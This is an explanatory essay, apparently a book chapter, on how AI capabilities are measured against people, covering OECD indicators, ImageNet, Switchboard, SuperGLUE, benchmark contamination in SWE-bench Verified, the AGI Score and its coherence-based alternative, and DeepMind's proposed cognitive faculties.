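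Most people could manage the file, but very few could write the bestseller. Almost nobody would therefore reach level five on every scale, and a machine that matched a typical adult in everything would fall short of the proposed AGI benchmark. The OECD accepted that its scales vary between average and expert performance, and listed clearer human baselines among the next steps. It had criticised Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* for defining superhuman AGI as outperforming all humans, which is hard to measure, but its own top level for creativity is similarly hard to measure.

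The I-athlon avoids part of this problem by using data from the people who take each test. If every event used the same group and the same cut-offs, level three would mean the same rank among those people in planning as in translation. But each event's developers can choose whether to define levels by age, proficiency or expertise, so the levels lose this comparability. The test-takers would also be people who chose to play on their phones, and they may be better at puzzles than the general population.

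### From levels to jobs

The OECD wanted to compare AI with what jobs require. Experts would rate the level a job or task needs on each scale, then subtract the level AI has reached. The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* includes an example from O\*NET, an American database of about 900 occupations. Adapting teaching methods and materials to the needs of different students requires level five in language, level five in social interaction and level four in problem solving. AI is at levels three, two and two on these scales, so the gaps are two, three and two.

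The OECD called these judgements tentative, and the one for language shows why. Level five includes the sense of tone and context that a teacher needs, but also the ability to learn any language quickly from a small amount of material, which no school expects of its teachers. Because each level combines several skills, rating a job at the top level for one of them may overstate how far AI is from doing the whole job.

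In May 2026 the OECD extended the method to occupations in general with an AI Capability Gap index, in which a low value means AI is close to meeting the work's requirements. According to InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026), the index is 0.8 for office and administrative support, 2.0 for production work, 2.5 for food preparation and serving, and 2.6 for sales. It is 5.8 for both legal work and teaching, and 6.4 for community and social service. Billing clerks and data entry keyers are at or near zero. If AI gained one level on the cognitive scales, exposure would spread to computing, business and finance, and parts of management, so updating the 2024 ratings could change the results considerably. The OECD described the index as a measure of potential exposure, since job losses also depend on costs, regulation and social choices.

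The largest possible gap on a five-level scale is four, so an index of 6.4 must be a sum of gaps from several scales. Adding them treats a missing level in manipulation as equal to a missing level in language, but the way the experts built the scales doesn't make them equal.

The total also doesn't show which ability is missing. If a cook's job needs level four in manipulation, robots are at level two, and AI meets every other requirement, the total gap is only two. That is smaller than the figure for sales, yet no robot could do the job. A lawyer's larger total may be spread over several abilities, so a language model could already take over many separate tasks, such as summarising documents.

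## Vision, speech and reading: benchmarks on which machines matched people

The OECD's experts often relied on judgement because people and machines had not taken the same formal tests. For a few abilities, though, researchers already had benchmarks with human scores for comparison. Machines passed the human score for recognising images in 2015, for transcribing telephone calls in 2016 and for answering questions about short English texts in 2021.

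### ImageNet and the trained annotator

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that crowd workers sorted into over 20,000 categories. Starting in 2010, researchers ran a yearly contest on 1,000 of the categories, including dog breeds and kitchen tools. All teams used the same 1.2 million training images and the same test images. A system could name five categories for each image, and its error was the share of images for which all five were wrong. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2014.

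*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes how the organisers measured human performance. Two annotators used a web page that showed a test image next to the list of 1,000 categories, with 13 example photographs for each, and clicked on five categories. Untrained people did poorly because they didn't know which categories existed, so both annotators practised first. One practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute and got 5.1% wrong. The other practised on 100, then labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. Nearly half of the second annotator's errors came from overlooking the right category in the list.

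The first annotator's error rate of 5.1% became the human score. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported a neural network with an error rate of 4.94%, a difference of two or three photographs in 1,500. The paper added that this did not show that machines were better than people at recognising objects in general. People's mistakes came mostly from confusing similar categories, such as the 120 kinds of dog, or forgetting that a category was on the list. About a fifth of the 2014 winner's mistakes involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, while the first annotator made no mistakes for that reason.

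The date when machines matched people depends on which person they are compared with. Machines were ahead of the second annotator by 2013, when the best entry had an error rate of 11.2%. Both annotators labelled 204 of the same images, and at least one of them was right on all but 2.4%. No contest winner beat that figure until 2017, when the error rate reached 2.25% and the organisers retired the classification contest. These comparisons are rough because the samples are small and the images differ.

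### The same test with new photographs

By then, developers had been adjusting their systems to the same ImageNet images for years, so the high scores might have reflected familiarity with those images. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new test set of 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave crowd workers the original labelling instructions. Single-guess accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best system dropped from 83% to 72%, and from 96% to 90% with five guesses, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

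Recht and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to their photographs being slightly harder, rather than to the systems' familiarity with the old ones. Years of tuning to the old images should have made the newest systems lose the most accuracy, but the systems kept almost the same order on the new images, and the more accurate ones lost slightly less. When the researchers kept only the easiest candidate photographs, the original scores returned almost exactly. People might also have done worse on the new images, so the human figure of 5.1% applies only to the old ones.

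Later studies explained much of the drop. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) describes a reanalysis that corrected for a statistical bias in how researchers replicate a dataset and reduced the unexplained drop from 11.7 points to about 3.6. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributed a substantial portion of the drop to photographs that show several of the listed objects, which were more common in the new set. A system that answers "desk" is marked wrong if the answer key says "computer mouse", even when the photograph shows both.

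### Telephone calls between strangers

Switchboard is a collection of recorded telephone conversations between strangers on assigned topics. Researchers score a transcript by its word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. For years they cited a human error rate of 4%. A Microsoft team that looked for the source of that number found only a reference to a "personal communication".

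In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) measured the human error rate themselves. Microsoft already sent dozens of hours of recordings a week to a commercial transcription firm, and one week the researchers added the test calls without saying that they were a test. One professional transcribed each recording from scratch and a second corrected the result. Like the machine, they heard short segments of one speaker at a time, without the other side of the conversation. The researchers did not report how many transcribers took part. The professionals' error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives. In the paper's revised version of February 2017, the machine's error rates were 5.8% and 11.0%.

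The setup measures how well transcribers do in ordinary work, but not how well a careful listener could do. On a different set of calls, earlier researchers had measured disagreements of 4.1% to 4.5% between very careful transcribers and 9.6% between quick ones. IBM researchers thought the transcribers' 5.9% error rate was rather high and commissioned their own transcription. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), they concluded that machines could reach parity on Switchboard but had not yet done so, and that parity on CallHome was "a distant dream". They noted that nearly all the training recordings resembled Switchboard, so the machines had little training on calls between relatives.

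### Sentences and whole articles

In 2018 another Microsoft team claimed that its system matched professional translators at translating Chinese news into English. Bilingual crowd workers had rated single sentences, and the team found no statistically significant difference between the human and machine translations. Hayes and Ford had objected to this kind of evidence in the Turing test, because judges may miss a real difference.

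Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, gave the same translations to professional translators averaging almost 14 years' experience. Four of them saw the Chinese original and chose the English version that better expressed its meaning. On single sentences, they preferred the human version in 86 of the 189 comparisons that did not end in a tie, not a significant difference. On whole articles, they preferred it in 104 of 178, a significant difference. Another four, who judged only the quality of the English, preferred the human version for both sentences and articles.

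One article was about an app whose name the human translator always translated as "WeChat Move the Car". The machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places. A rater who sees one sentence at a time can't notice the inconsistency. Because the machine translated each sentence separately, rating the sentences separately hid its main weakness.

### SuperGLUE and the crowd workers

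GLUE, released in 2018, combined nine tests of English understanding into one average. By July 2019 the best system had scored 88.4, against 87.1 for people. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) replaced GLUE with eight harder tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do. The team tested candidate tasks on crowd workers and on BERT, a Google language model, and dropped those on which BERT came too close to people. On one rejected task, BERT scored 91.9% and the crowd workers 84%. People's initial lead of 89.8 to 71.5 was therefore partly due to this selection.

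Earlier papers supplied the human scores for four of the eight tasks. For the others, Wang and colleagues hired crowd workers at an average of $23.75 an hour. The workers practised on up to 30 examples with answers, and only those who scored at or above the median went on to the real questions, usually 100 per task. Five workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted as the human answer.

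In January 2021 two systems passed the human score of 89.8 on the SuperGLUE language benchmark. Endicott, in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*, reported that a Google system scored 90.2 on 5 January and Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 90.3 a day later. Microsoft's score came from several models combined, and a single DeBERTa model scored 89.9. Microsoft wrote that the model was "by no means" at human level in understanding language, because people can take on a new task with few or no examples.

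*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) lists the results of the five leading systems on each task. The table gives the best score of the five.

| Task | What it asks | People | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| CB | Judge whether a speaker holds a claim to be true | 95.8 | 98.6 |
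| COPA | Pick the likelier cause or effect of an event | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| MultiRC | Mark every right answer to a question about a paragraph | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| ReCoRD | Fill in a missing name from a news article | 91.7 | 96.4 |
| RTE | Decide whether one sentence follows from another | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| WiC | Decide whether a word means the same in two sentences | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| WSC | Decide what a pronoun refers to | 100.0 | 98.6 |

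People still led on three of the eight tasks, despite their lower average. That average depended heavily on MultiRC, a task on which SuperGLUE averages two measures. On the stricter measure, which requires a reader to mark every answer to a question correctly, people scored only 51.9. If the four people who took MultiRC had scored five points higher on both measures, the human average would have been 90.4, and neither of the January systems would have passed it.

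Declerck and colleagues found reasons to think these readers could have done better. Nobody had reported their pay, and the answer key had mistakes. For one question about what changes an object's motion, the key marked "Mass of the object" as right and "The object's mass" as wrong. For BoolQ, people had answered only 100 of more than 3,000 test questions, while the systems had answered all of them. The workers on ReCoRD had earned about $3.60 an hour. Systems could also pick up accidental patterns that people had no way to learn, such as a negative word that usually signalled a contradiction. The group concluded that there was no real evidence that language models were superhuman or that people were still better.

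### What the matches established

A machine that matched people on one of these benchmarks did one task, on one kind of material, about as accurately as the people who had tried it. Switchboard provides nearly the right comparison for a firm that needs transcripts of calls between strangers, because the people tested were professionals doing their usual work. The ImageNet result is less useful to a shop that wants a camera to find small screws, because the machine did worse than the annotator on small objects.

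The results were weaker evidence about vision, hearing or understanding in general, and whether a test measures the ability it is named after is a separate question. No single system matched people on all of these benchmarks. The ImageNet network could not transcribe a phone call, and DeBERTa could not process images. SuperGLUE's rules let a team train a separate copy of its model for each task, as Wang and colleagues did with BERT, so a single entry could be close to a switch system.

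### How a benchmark wears out

A new benchmark separates systems well because most of them do badly on it. On GLUE, OpenAI's first GPT model scored 72.8 and BERT scored 80.2, a difference too large to be an accident. As scores approach the maximum, which is called saturation, the gaps shrink to a few tenths of a point, and chance or a handful of flawed questions can decide which system comes first. GLUE reached saturation in little more than a year.

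Mistakes in the answer key matter more as systems improve, because they account for much of the error that remains when scores are high. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, had seven trained annotators relabel all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, the part on which most researchers report results. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, and a third of the images had several valid labels. One snake labelled as a Saharan horned viper was a sidewinder, which the team confirmed by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist based in Utah.

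By their counts, the old label is wrong on 8.6% of the images that show at least one listed object, so a person who always named something really in the picture would score at most 91.4% against the old labels. EVA-02, a vision model trained for this task, scores 91.3%, but gives a valid answer on only about a third of the images whose old label is wrong. Any large further gain against the old labels would have to come from matching the wrong ones.

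The third problem is that a language model's training text can include published test questions along with their answers, so the model may recall an answer instead of working it out. People who took the test for the human baseline had no such help.

SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, suffered from all three problems. OpenAI released it in August 2024 with 500 tasks taken from problem reports in 12 open-source projects. A model receives a report and the project's code and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. Three engineers had checked each candidate task. In the six months to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI looked into why.

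OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious flaws. In one, the tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so correct fixes that used another name failed. The flawed tasks, about 82 in all, make up 16% of the benchmark, so a system that solved every sound task and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%, close to the best score at the time.

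GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned a setting that the tests required but the task description left out. The model had learned about the setting from the project's release notes. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification code. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

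Keeping only the hardest items of a worn-out benchmark can increase the share of wrong labels, because a mislabelled item looks hard whichever system is tested. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) tested this on the images that Recht's group collected. A group of 36 models got 72% of the whole set right, but only 23% of the images kept by one strict filter for difficulty. They got 45% right on the kept images with verified labels, so much of the apparent difficulty came from wrong labels.

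### The same abilities since

On the original ImageNet validation images, AlexNet, which won the 2012 contest, was right 56.5% of the time with a single guess. The best system that Recht's group tested reached 82.9%, and EVA-02 has since passed 91%. General-purpose models are behind the specialists on this task. GPT-5.4, a language model that also accepts images, scores 72.5% with the old labels and 77.6% with the corrected ones. It gains more from the correction than EVA-02 does, probably because it learned less from ImageNet's labels and so did not pick up their errors.

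Results on language tests have changed more. No program came near the pass mark in the 2016 Winograd contest, but the leading systems on SuperGLUE score nearly 99% on an easier, yes-or-no version of the test. In early 2023, ChatGPT, given no examples, scored only 58 on COPA, where guessing scores 50, while specialised systems scored over 99. Today's language models often need only an example or two to do a task. In 2021, Microsoft named this ability as the advantage people still had.

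A later paper from Alexander Waibel's research group claimed superhuman performance on conversational speech for a system that keeps up with the speaker. Current language models can translate a whole article at once, which the 2018 translation system could not do. Testing a new claim of parity would still require professional readers and complete documents, because fluent sentences make the remaining errors harder to find.

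Models can now also help correct the answer keys. In an earlier study, the group that relabelled ImageNet looked at difficult images on which GPT-4o disagreed with its trained annotators. The annotators accepted the model's answer or added it to their own in about half of the cases, and were right in the other half.

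## The AGI Score: ten abilities and one percentage

SuperGLUE's designers averaged eight language tasks into one number. In October 2025, Hendrycks, Song and 31 colleagues did something similar for human thinking as a whole in *A Definition of AGI*. They defined AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as wide-ranging and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. They took their requirements from psychologists' research on intelligence tests, grouped them into ten abilities worth ten points each, and called the total the AGI Score. A system that scores 100% is AGI by their definition. Gary Marcus, a co-author, had not wanted the Turing Championships to produce a single number.

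### How psychologists found the abilities

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single factor, general intelligence or *g*, affects all the scores. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), one factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's results, so narrower abilities could explain some of the rest.

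Psychologists look for these abilities with factor analysis, which infers them from correlations between test scores. Suppose a thousand people take a vocabulary test, a history quiz and two puzzles about rotating shapes. Vocabulary and history scores correlate at 0.60, the two puzzles at 0.56, and each verbal test with each puzzle at only 0.25. A single factor cannot reproduce this pattern, but two can, one for knowledge and one for spatial skill. The analyst gives each test a loading, a number for how strongly it depends on its factor. Multiplying the loadings of two tests on the same factor predicts their correlation, so loadings of 0.80 and 0.75 for the verbal tests give 0.60. The correlation of 0.25 between verbal tests and puzzles means that the two factors are also correlated, and a more general factor above them can account for that.

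In 1993 the American psychologist John Carroll published a hierarchy of abilities based on his reanalysis of hundreds of sets of test results. It has general intelligence at the top, a small number of broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Raymond Cattell and John Horn had developed a related theory that separates reasoning about unfamiliar problems from acquired knowledge. Kevin McGrew, another of the 33 authors, combined the two into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider the best-supported model of human intelligence. They note that since around 2000, designers of nearly all the major tests that psychologists give one-on-one have followed it, openly or not.

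### From sixteen abilities to ten

An older list by McGrew, which *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces, has 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues left out smell, touch, the sense of one's own movements and physical coordination, because they wanted to measure the mind rather than its sensors or limbs. They merged two kinds of knowledge into one ability and several kinds of speed into another. They split long-term memory into two abilities, storing new information and retrieving it.

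| Ability (10 points each) | What a tester checks | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters, comprehension, essays, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, discovering rules, other people's beliefs, planning, adapting when a rule changes | 0 | 7 |
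| Working memory | Holding and altering words, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling people, stories and procedures in a later session | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly; not making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising, generating, rotating and searching images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, sounding natural, judging rhythm and pitch | 0 | 6 |
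| Speed | Ten quick tasks, such as copying text or reacting to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The paper's abstract gives GPT-5 a score of 58%. Its summary table lists five points for working memory, but the individual results for that ability add up to four, which makes the total 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues also give 57% on the project's website.

GPT-5 earned 29 of the 30 points for knowledge, language and mathematics, and none for storing new memories. To test storage, a tester might introduce the system to several fictional people, let it process 48 hours of other material, and then ask in a new session which person is the botanist. Neither model passed any such test.

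Hendrycks and colleagues defined the AGI Score with task descriptions and examples, not one fixed set of questions, and in many cases named a benchmark and a pass mark. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time, and can reword the questions if they suspect that a model has memorised the answers. The score can therefore remain useful after a benchmark is saturated. But graders may disagree about whether an essay is clear or a voice sounds natural.

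### How a system earns its ten points

Working memory is the ability to hold information in mind and change it. Its ten points are divided by type of material:

- text, two points. One is for remembering a short sequence, the other for updating a list, for example by removing "green" and putting "purple" at the front;
- sound, two points. The system recognises a voice it heard earlier, and repeats a sentence in a deeper voice as a question;
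- images, four points. It recognises pictures it has seen, edits an image step by step, works out where the stove is from a video of a kitchen, and answers questions about a film of up to three hours;
- combinations, two points. It remembers which picture went with which word, and watches and listens to two streams at once, reporting when an item matches the one two steps earlier.

Each part is worth one point, with no partial credit. The pass mark for the two-stream test is 85%. The kitchen test requires more than 80% on one benchmark of spatial memory and 90% on another. Other parts, such as finishing a sketch, depend on the grader's judgement. GPT-4 earned only the two text points. GPT-5 earned those two, plus one of the four points for images and one of the two for combinations.

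A pass mark hides progress below it, since a system that scores 79% on a test with a mark of 80% gets the same zero as one that guesses. The rules are also stricter for some points than for others. In visual processing, a system earns two of the four points for perception by mastering any one of five tasks, such as captioning a photograph. Two further points, for visual reasoning, require more than 80% on each of five benchmarks, including one on reading clock faces, so a system that passes only four of them gets neither point.

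### Scores since GPT-5

In August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, uses the same published table. Some later results apply to individual items. For image recognition, the scheme requires more than 85% on ImageNet, and GPT-5.4 misses that threshold with both the original and the corrected labels.

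GPT-5 got no credit for adaptation, the ability to notice from feedback alone that a rule has changed. Hendrycks and colleagues related this item to ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with unstated rules. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with one adapted to the model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The item's official test is a card-sorting task, and a clear pass would add only one point out of 100 to the total.

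Adam Khoja, one of the 33 authors, estimated in ZDNet Korea's *범용 인공지능, 2028년에 온다* ("AGI Is Coming in 2028") that there was a 50% chance a model would score at least 95% by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The group thought only the gap in lasting memory needed a research breakthrough and expected ordinary engineering to close the others.

### What an average conceals

Hendrycks and colleagues compared a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest part. But their AGI Score adds up the points for each ability, so a strong ability can make up for a weak one. They acknowledged that a system could score 90% overall with zero for storing memories, and would then have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommended reporting the score for each ability alongside the total.

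Other ways of combining the ten scores penalise a gap more than the arithmetic mean does. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root. The harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of their reciprocals, and the minimum is the lowest score. The table applies all four methods to three invented systems, with each ability scored from 0 to 100.

| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
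|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine abilities at 100, one at 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nine abilities at 100, one at 10 | 91 | 79 | 53 | 10 |
| All ten abilities at 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The arithmetic mean gives the amnesiac system and the balanced one the same score. The minimum separates them, but it depends only on the worst ability, so a system with ten scores of 10 would tie with the one in the second row. The geometric mean jumps from 0 to 79 when the score for the missing ability rises from 0 to 10.

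Under all four methods, a complete AGI must score 100% on every ability, because no ability can score above 100% to make up for a weaker one. The choice of method matters for any lower total, including Khoja's forecast. An average of 95%, for example, could mean full marks on nine abilities and half marks on lasting memory.

### The coherence-based measure

Fares Fourati of KAUST, a Saudi university, objected to the plain average in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*. Instead of choosing one kind of mean, Fourati used a formula that covers many of them:

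M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores, and p controls how far a strength can offset a weakness. The formula gives the arithmetic mean at p = 1, the harmonic mean at p = −1, and the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Lowering p brings the result closer to the lowest of the ten scores. Fourati's coherence score is the average of M(p) over all p from −1 to 1. M(p) falls as p falls when a system's scores are uneven, but it stays constant when they are all equal, so the coherence score then equals the ordinary average.

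| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5 scores above 50 out of 100 on the ordinary average but below 25 on the coherence score. The hypothetical system with nine abilities at 100 and one at 0 would score 90 on the average and about 38 on the coherence score.

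The 16 in GPT-5's row is an artefact of how zeros were handled. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, so its geometric mean should be zero. But the formula doesn't work when p is negative and a score is zero, so Fourati replaced each zero with a millionth of full marks. Replacing them with a thousandth would have given 31 instead of 16. The coherence score is less sensitive to this choice and would be about 22 if the zeros were kept.

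The coherence score is very sensitive to the first point a system earns in an ability. If GPT-5 passed a single one-point memory item, such as repeating a phone number it had seen in an earlier session, its average would rise from 58 to 59, but its coherence score would double from 24 to about 49. Fourati regarded large gains from repairing the weakest ability as a merit of the method. That is reasonable when scores are precise, but here a zero means only that the system missed every pass mark, and it may be nearly as capable as a system that just cleared one.

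Fourati also argued that the stricter figures agree better with hard reasoning benchmarks. GPT-5 had scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-4 about 6% on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. These comparisons offer little support, because a percentage of puzzles solved and an average over ten abilities are not on the same scale. By the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 85% on ARC-AGI-2.

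A second trial used 17 published benchmarks instead of the ten abilities. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a coherence score of 67, compared with an ordinary average of about 72. Its coherence score was much higher than GPT-5's 24, partly because none of the 17 benchmarks tests whether a model remembers anything from an earlier session. Fourati warned that no formula can make up for an ability the benchmarks omit.

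### Whether human abilities divide up machines

Factor analysis finds the ways people differ. A test on which every adult gets full marks produces no correlations, so it cannot contribute to a factor, and designers of intelligence tests have little use for it. Nearly everyone can decide what to do next without an instruction, or recognise a colleague who has changed coats. A list that began with differences between people could omit abilities like these, even though a machine might lack them.

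The factors may also resemble parts of a mind less than their names suggest. Psychologists have argued for over a century about whether *g* causes good test results or only summarizes them. Krakauer notes that correlations between test results also arise easily if different tests draw on overlapping processes. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves refer readers to critics of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory.

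GPT-5's results suggest that a machine's abilities might instead be divided first into text, images and sound. It passed the two text items in working memory and the speed tests for reading, copying and arithmetic, but few of the items that involved images or sounds. On puzzles that require finding the rule behind a pattern, it did nearly as well as people when the puzzle was in words but poorly when it was a picture. According to ZDNet Korea, the group suspected that the model had trouble seeing the picture, not reasoning about it.

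Running a factor analysis on models instead of people would not settle the matter by itself. People are separate individuals from one population, but developers build each model to improve on earlier ones and train most of them on overlapping text. Krakauer points out that this alone makes scores rise together, because early models are bad at everything and later ones are good at everything.

The list of requirements can be defended against this objection because it specifies what a system must be able to do, not how its abilities are organized internally. If well-educated adults can store new memories and rotate shapes, a machine that matches them must be able to do so too, whatever its own factors are. The same defense doesn't work for the percentage, because the number of abilities determines how much each one counts.

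### Whether equal weights make sense

In people, tests of on-the-spot reasoning predict performance on other mental tasks well, which would be a reason to give reasoning more weight. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that this connection may not hold for machines. They gave each ability a 10% weight because they did not know which ones matter most, and accepted that other weights could be reasonable.

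Even with equal weights, the score depends on how the abilities are divided. If storing and retrieving memories counted as one ability, as they did on McGrew's older list, GPT-5 would average 61% over nine abilities instead of 57% over ten. Treating some abilities as more important than others can change the score more. If reasoning, working memory and memory storage each counted for 20% and the other seven shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 48%. If knowledge, language and mathematics each counted for 20% instead, it would score 74%.

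GPT-5 beats GPT-4 under all of these weights, so the finding that models improved is secure. How far GPT-5 remained from human-level AI is much less certain, so its 57% score should not be read as the share of the distance covered. The weights within abilities are debatable too. Inferring an unstated rule from feedback is worth one point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, while transcribing speech is worth four.

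### Which well-educated adult

The meaning of "human-level" depends on which people it refers to, and *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that people differ in education, culture and the tools they can use. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, adds that such phrases don't specify the tasks or the conditions of access and effort.

The AGI Score settles much of this by specifying the tasks and, often, whether the system may use tools or how long it has. It doesn't require the combined expertise of all educated people, so a system need not have the skills of both a surgeon and a tax lawyer.

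The people a system is compared with are harder to identify, because the standard changes from item to item. A system has to match the average well-educated adult for speed, but in science and history it needs the top grade on American exams for advanced high-school students, which often puts a candidate in about the top fifth. Full marks for discovering rules require the 90th percentile on a set of pattern puzzles, and proficiency in algebra requires solving problems from school mathematics contests. Most graduates would lose points somewhere, and Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that 100% describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list. Their examples are in English and several of the culture questions are about the United States, so an equally educated person in Jakarta would lose more points.

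A standard that few people meet can still be a good one, but it makes GPT-5's 57% hard to interpret. If the typical graduate scored 80%, GPT-5 would be 23 points behind that graduate rather than 43. Hendrycks and colleagues did not report giving the whole set of tests to a group of people. Testing a few hundred graduates under the same rules would provide a human baseline and show whether any of them has a profile as uneven as GPT-5's.

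### Strengths that hide weaknesses

An uneven system can look more capable than it is when its developers use a strength to cover a weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion". Their main example is the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. A coding assistant that cannot learn a company's code can instead reread all of it in its context window for every question, so it seems to know the code without having learned it.

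This takes a lot of computation, and it stops working as experience builds up. If an assistant takes in 50,000 words each working day and its window holds 750,000, the window is full after 15 days, and the assistant must drop some of the material to take in more. A new employee is only beginning to be useful at that point. Hendrycks and colleagues added that very long contexts can also overload the model's attention.

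Internet search can hide a weakness in the same way. A model that makes up facts will do so less often if it can look them up, but search does not help it remember what a customer told it last week. The tests are meant to block both workarounds. Testers give the memory items in a new session, and they switch off tools such as internet search for both the memory items and the test of made-up facts.

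The rules do not clearly settle whether a program has lasting memory if it writes notes to itself and rereads them in the next session. Such a program could pass several of the items, because a person's hobby or the steps of a cipher fit easily into a few lines. People also rely on aids, and doctors aren't faulted for checking a patient's notes. For an employer who only needs the work done, a machine that keeps good notes has solved the memory problem.

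Notes are less useful for skills that improve with practice. A translator who has worked for one author for a year makes hundreds of small choices that no style sheet lists. A tester could give a note-taking system and a group of people the same unfamiliar kind of work for a month, correct their mistakes, and compare how much each improves. If the system improves as much as the people do, the tester has little reason to mark it down for using notes. If it still makes its first-week mistakes in the fourth week, it has a gap that its notes would hide in a test made up of a few questions about names and hobbies.

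## Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles and the human baseline

Hendrycks and colleagues reported no human baseline for the AGI Score as a whole. Testing people is central to Google DeepMind's approach, which grew out of *Levels of AGI* (2023). In that paper, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues rated systems on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can handle. A "competent" system does at least as well as 50% of skilled adults, an "expert" system 90%, and a "virtuoso" system 99%, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. They rated narrow and general ability separately, so Deep Blue was a virtuoso at chess, while ChatGPT was only "emerging" AGI, about equal to an unskilled person or slightly better. According to The Decoder, the group hoped the levels would help people compare AI systems, as the levels of autonomous driving do for cars. But Morris and colleagues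 offered no set of tests, and Fletcher and Khan point out in *Pathways to AGI* (2026) that the levels leave open which tasks should count.

In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues published *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which proposed a way to build the tests and the human comparison together. The group included Morris and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who helped coin the term AGI.

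### Ten faculties

Their list of requirements draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. It contains ten broad groups of abilities, which they call cognitive faculties.

| Faculty | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in images, sound and text | Telling where a sound comes from |
| Generation | Producing text, speech and actions | Operating a computer with a mouse and keyboard |
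| Attention | Concentrating on what matters | Staying focused on a long task |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills | Picking up a skill by watching someone |
| Memory | Keeping information over time | Remembering to buy milk on reaching the shop |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Finding the likeliest explanation for a set of clues |
| Metacognition | Knowing, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking | Judging how likely an answer is to be right |
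| Executive functions | Directing behaviour toward a goal | Suppressing a habit that doesn't suit the situation |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions in a particular field | Working out the pattern in a new kind of puzzle |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social situations and responding suitably | Working out what another person believes |

Problem solving and social cognition are composite faculties, because each draws on several of the eight basic ones. Social cognition includes deception and persuasion, so a system that deceives well would score higher in a full profile. Burnell and colleagues noted that both skills could be considered harmful, depending on the context.

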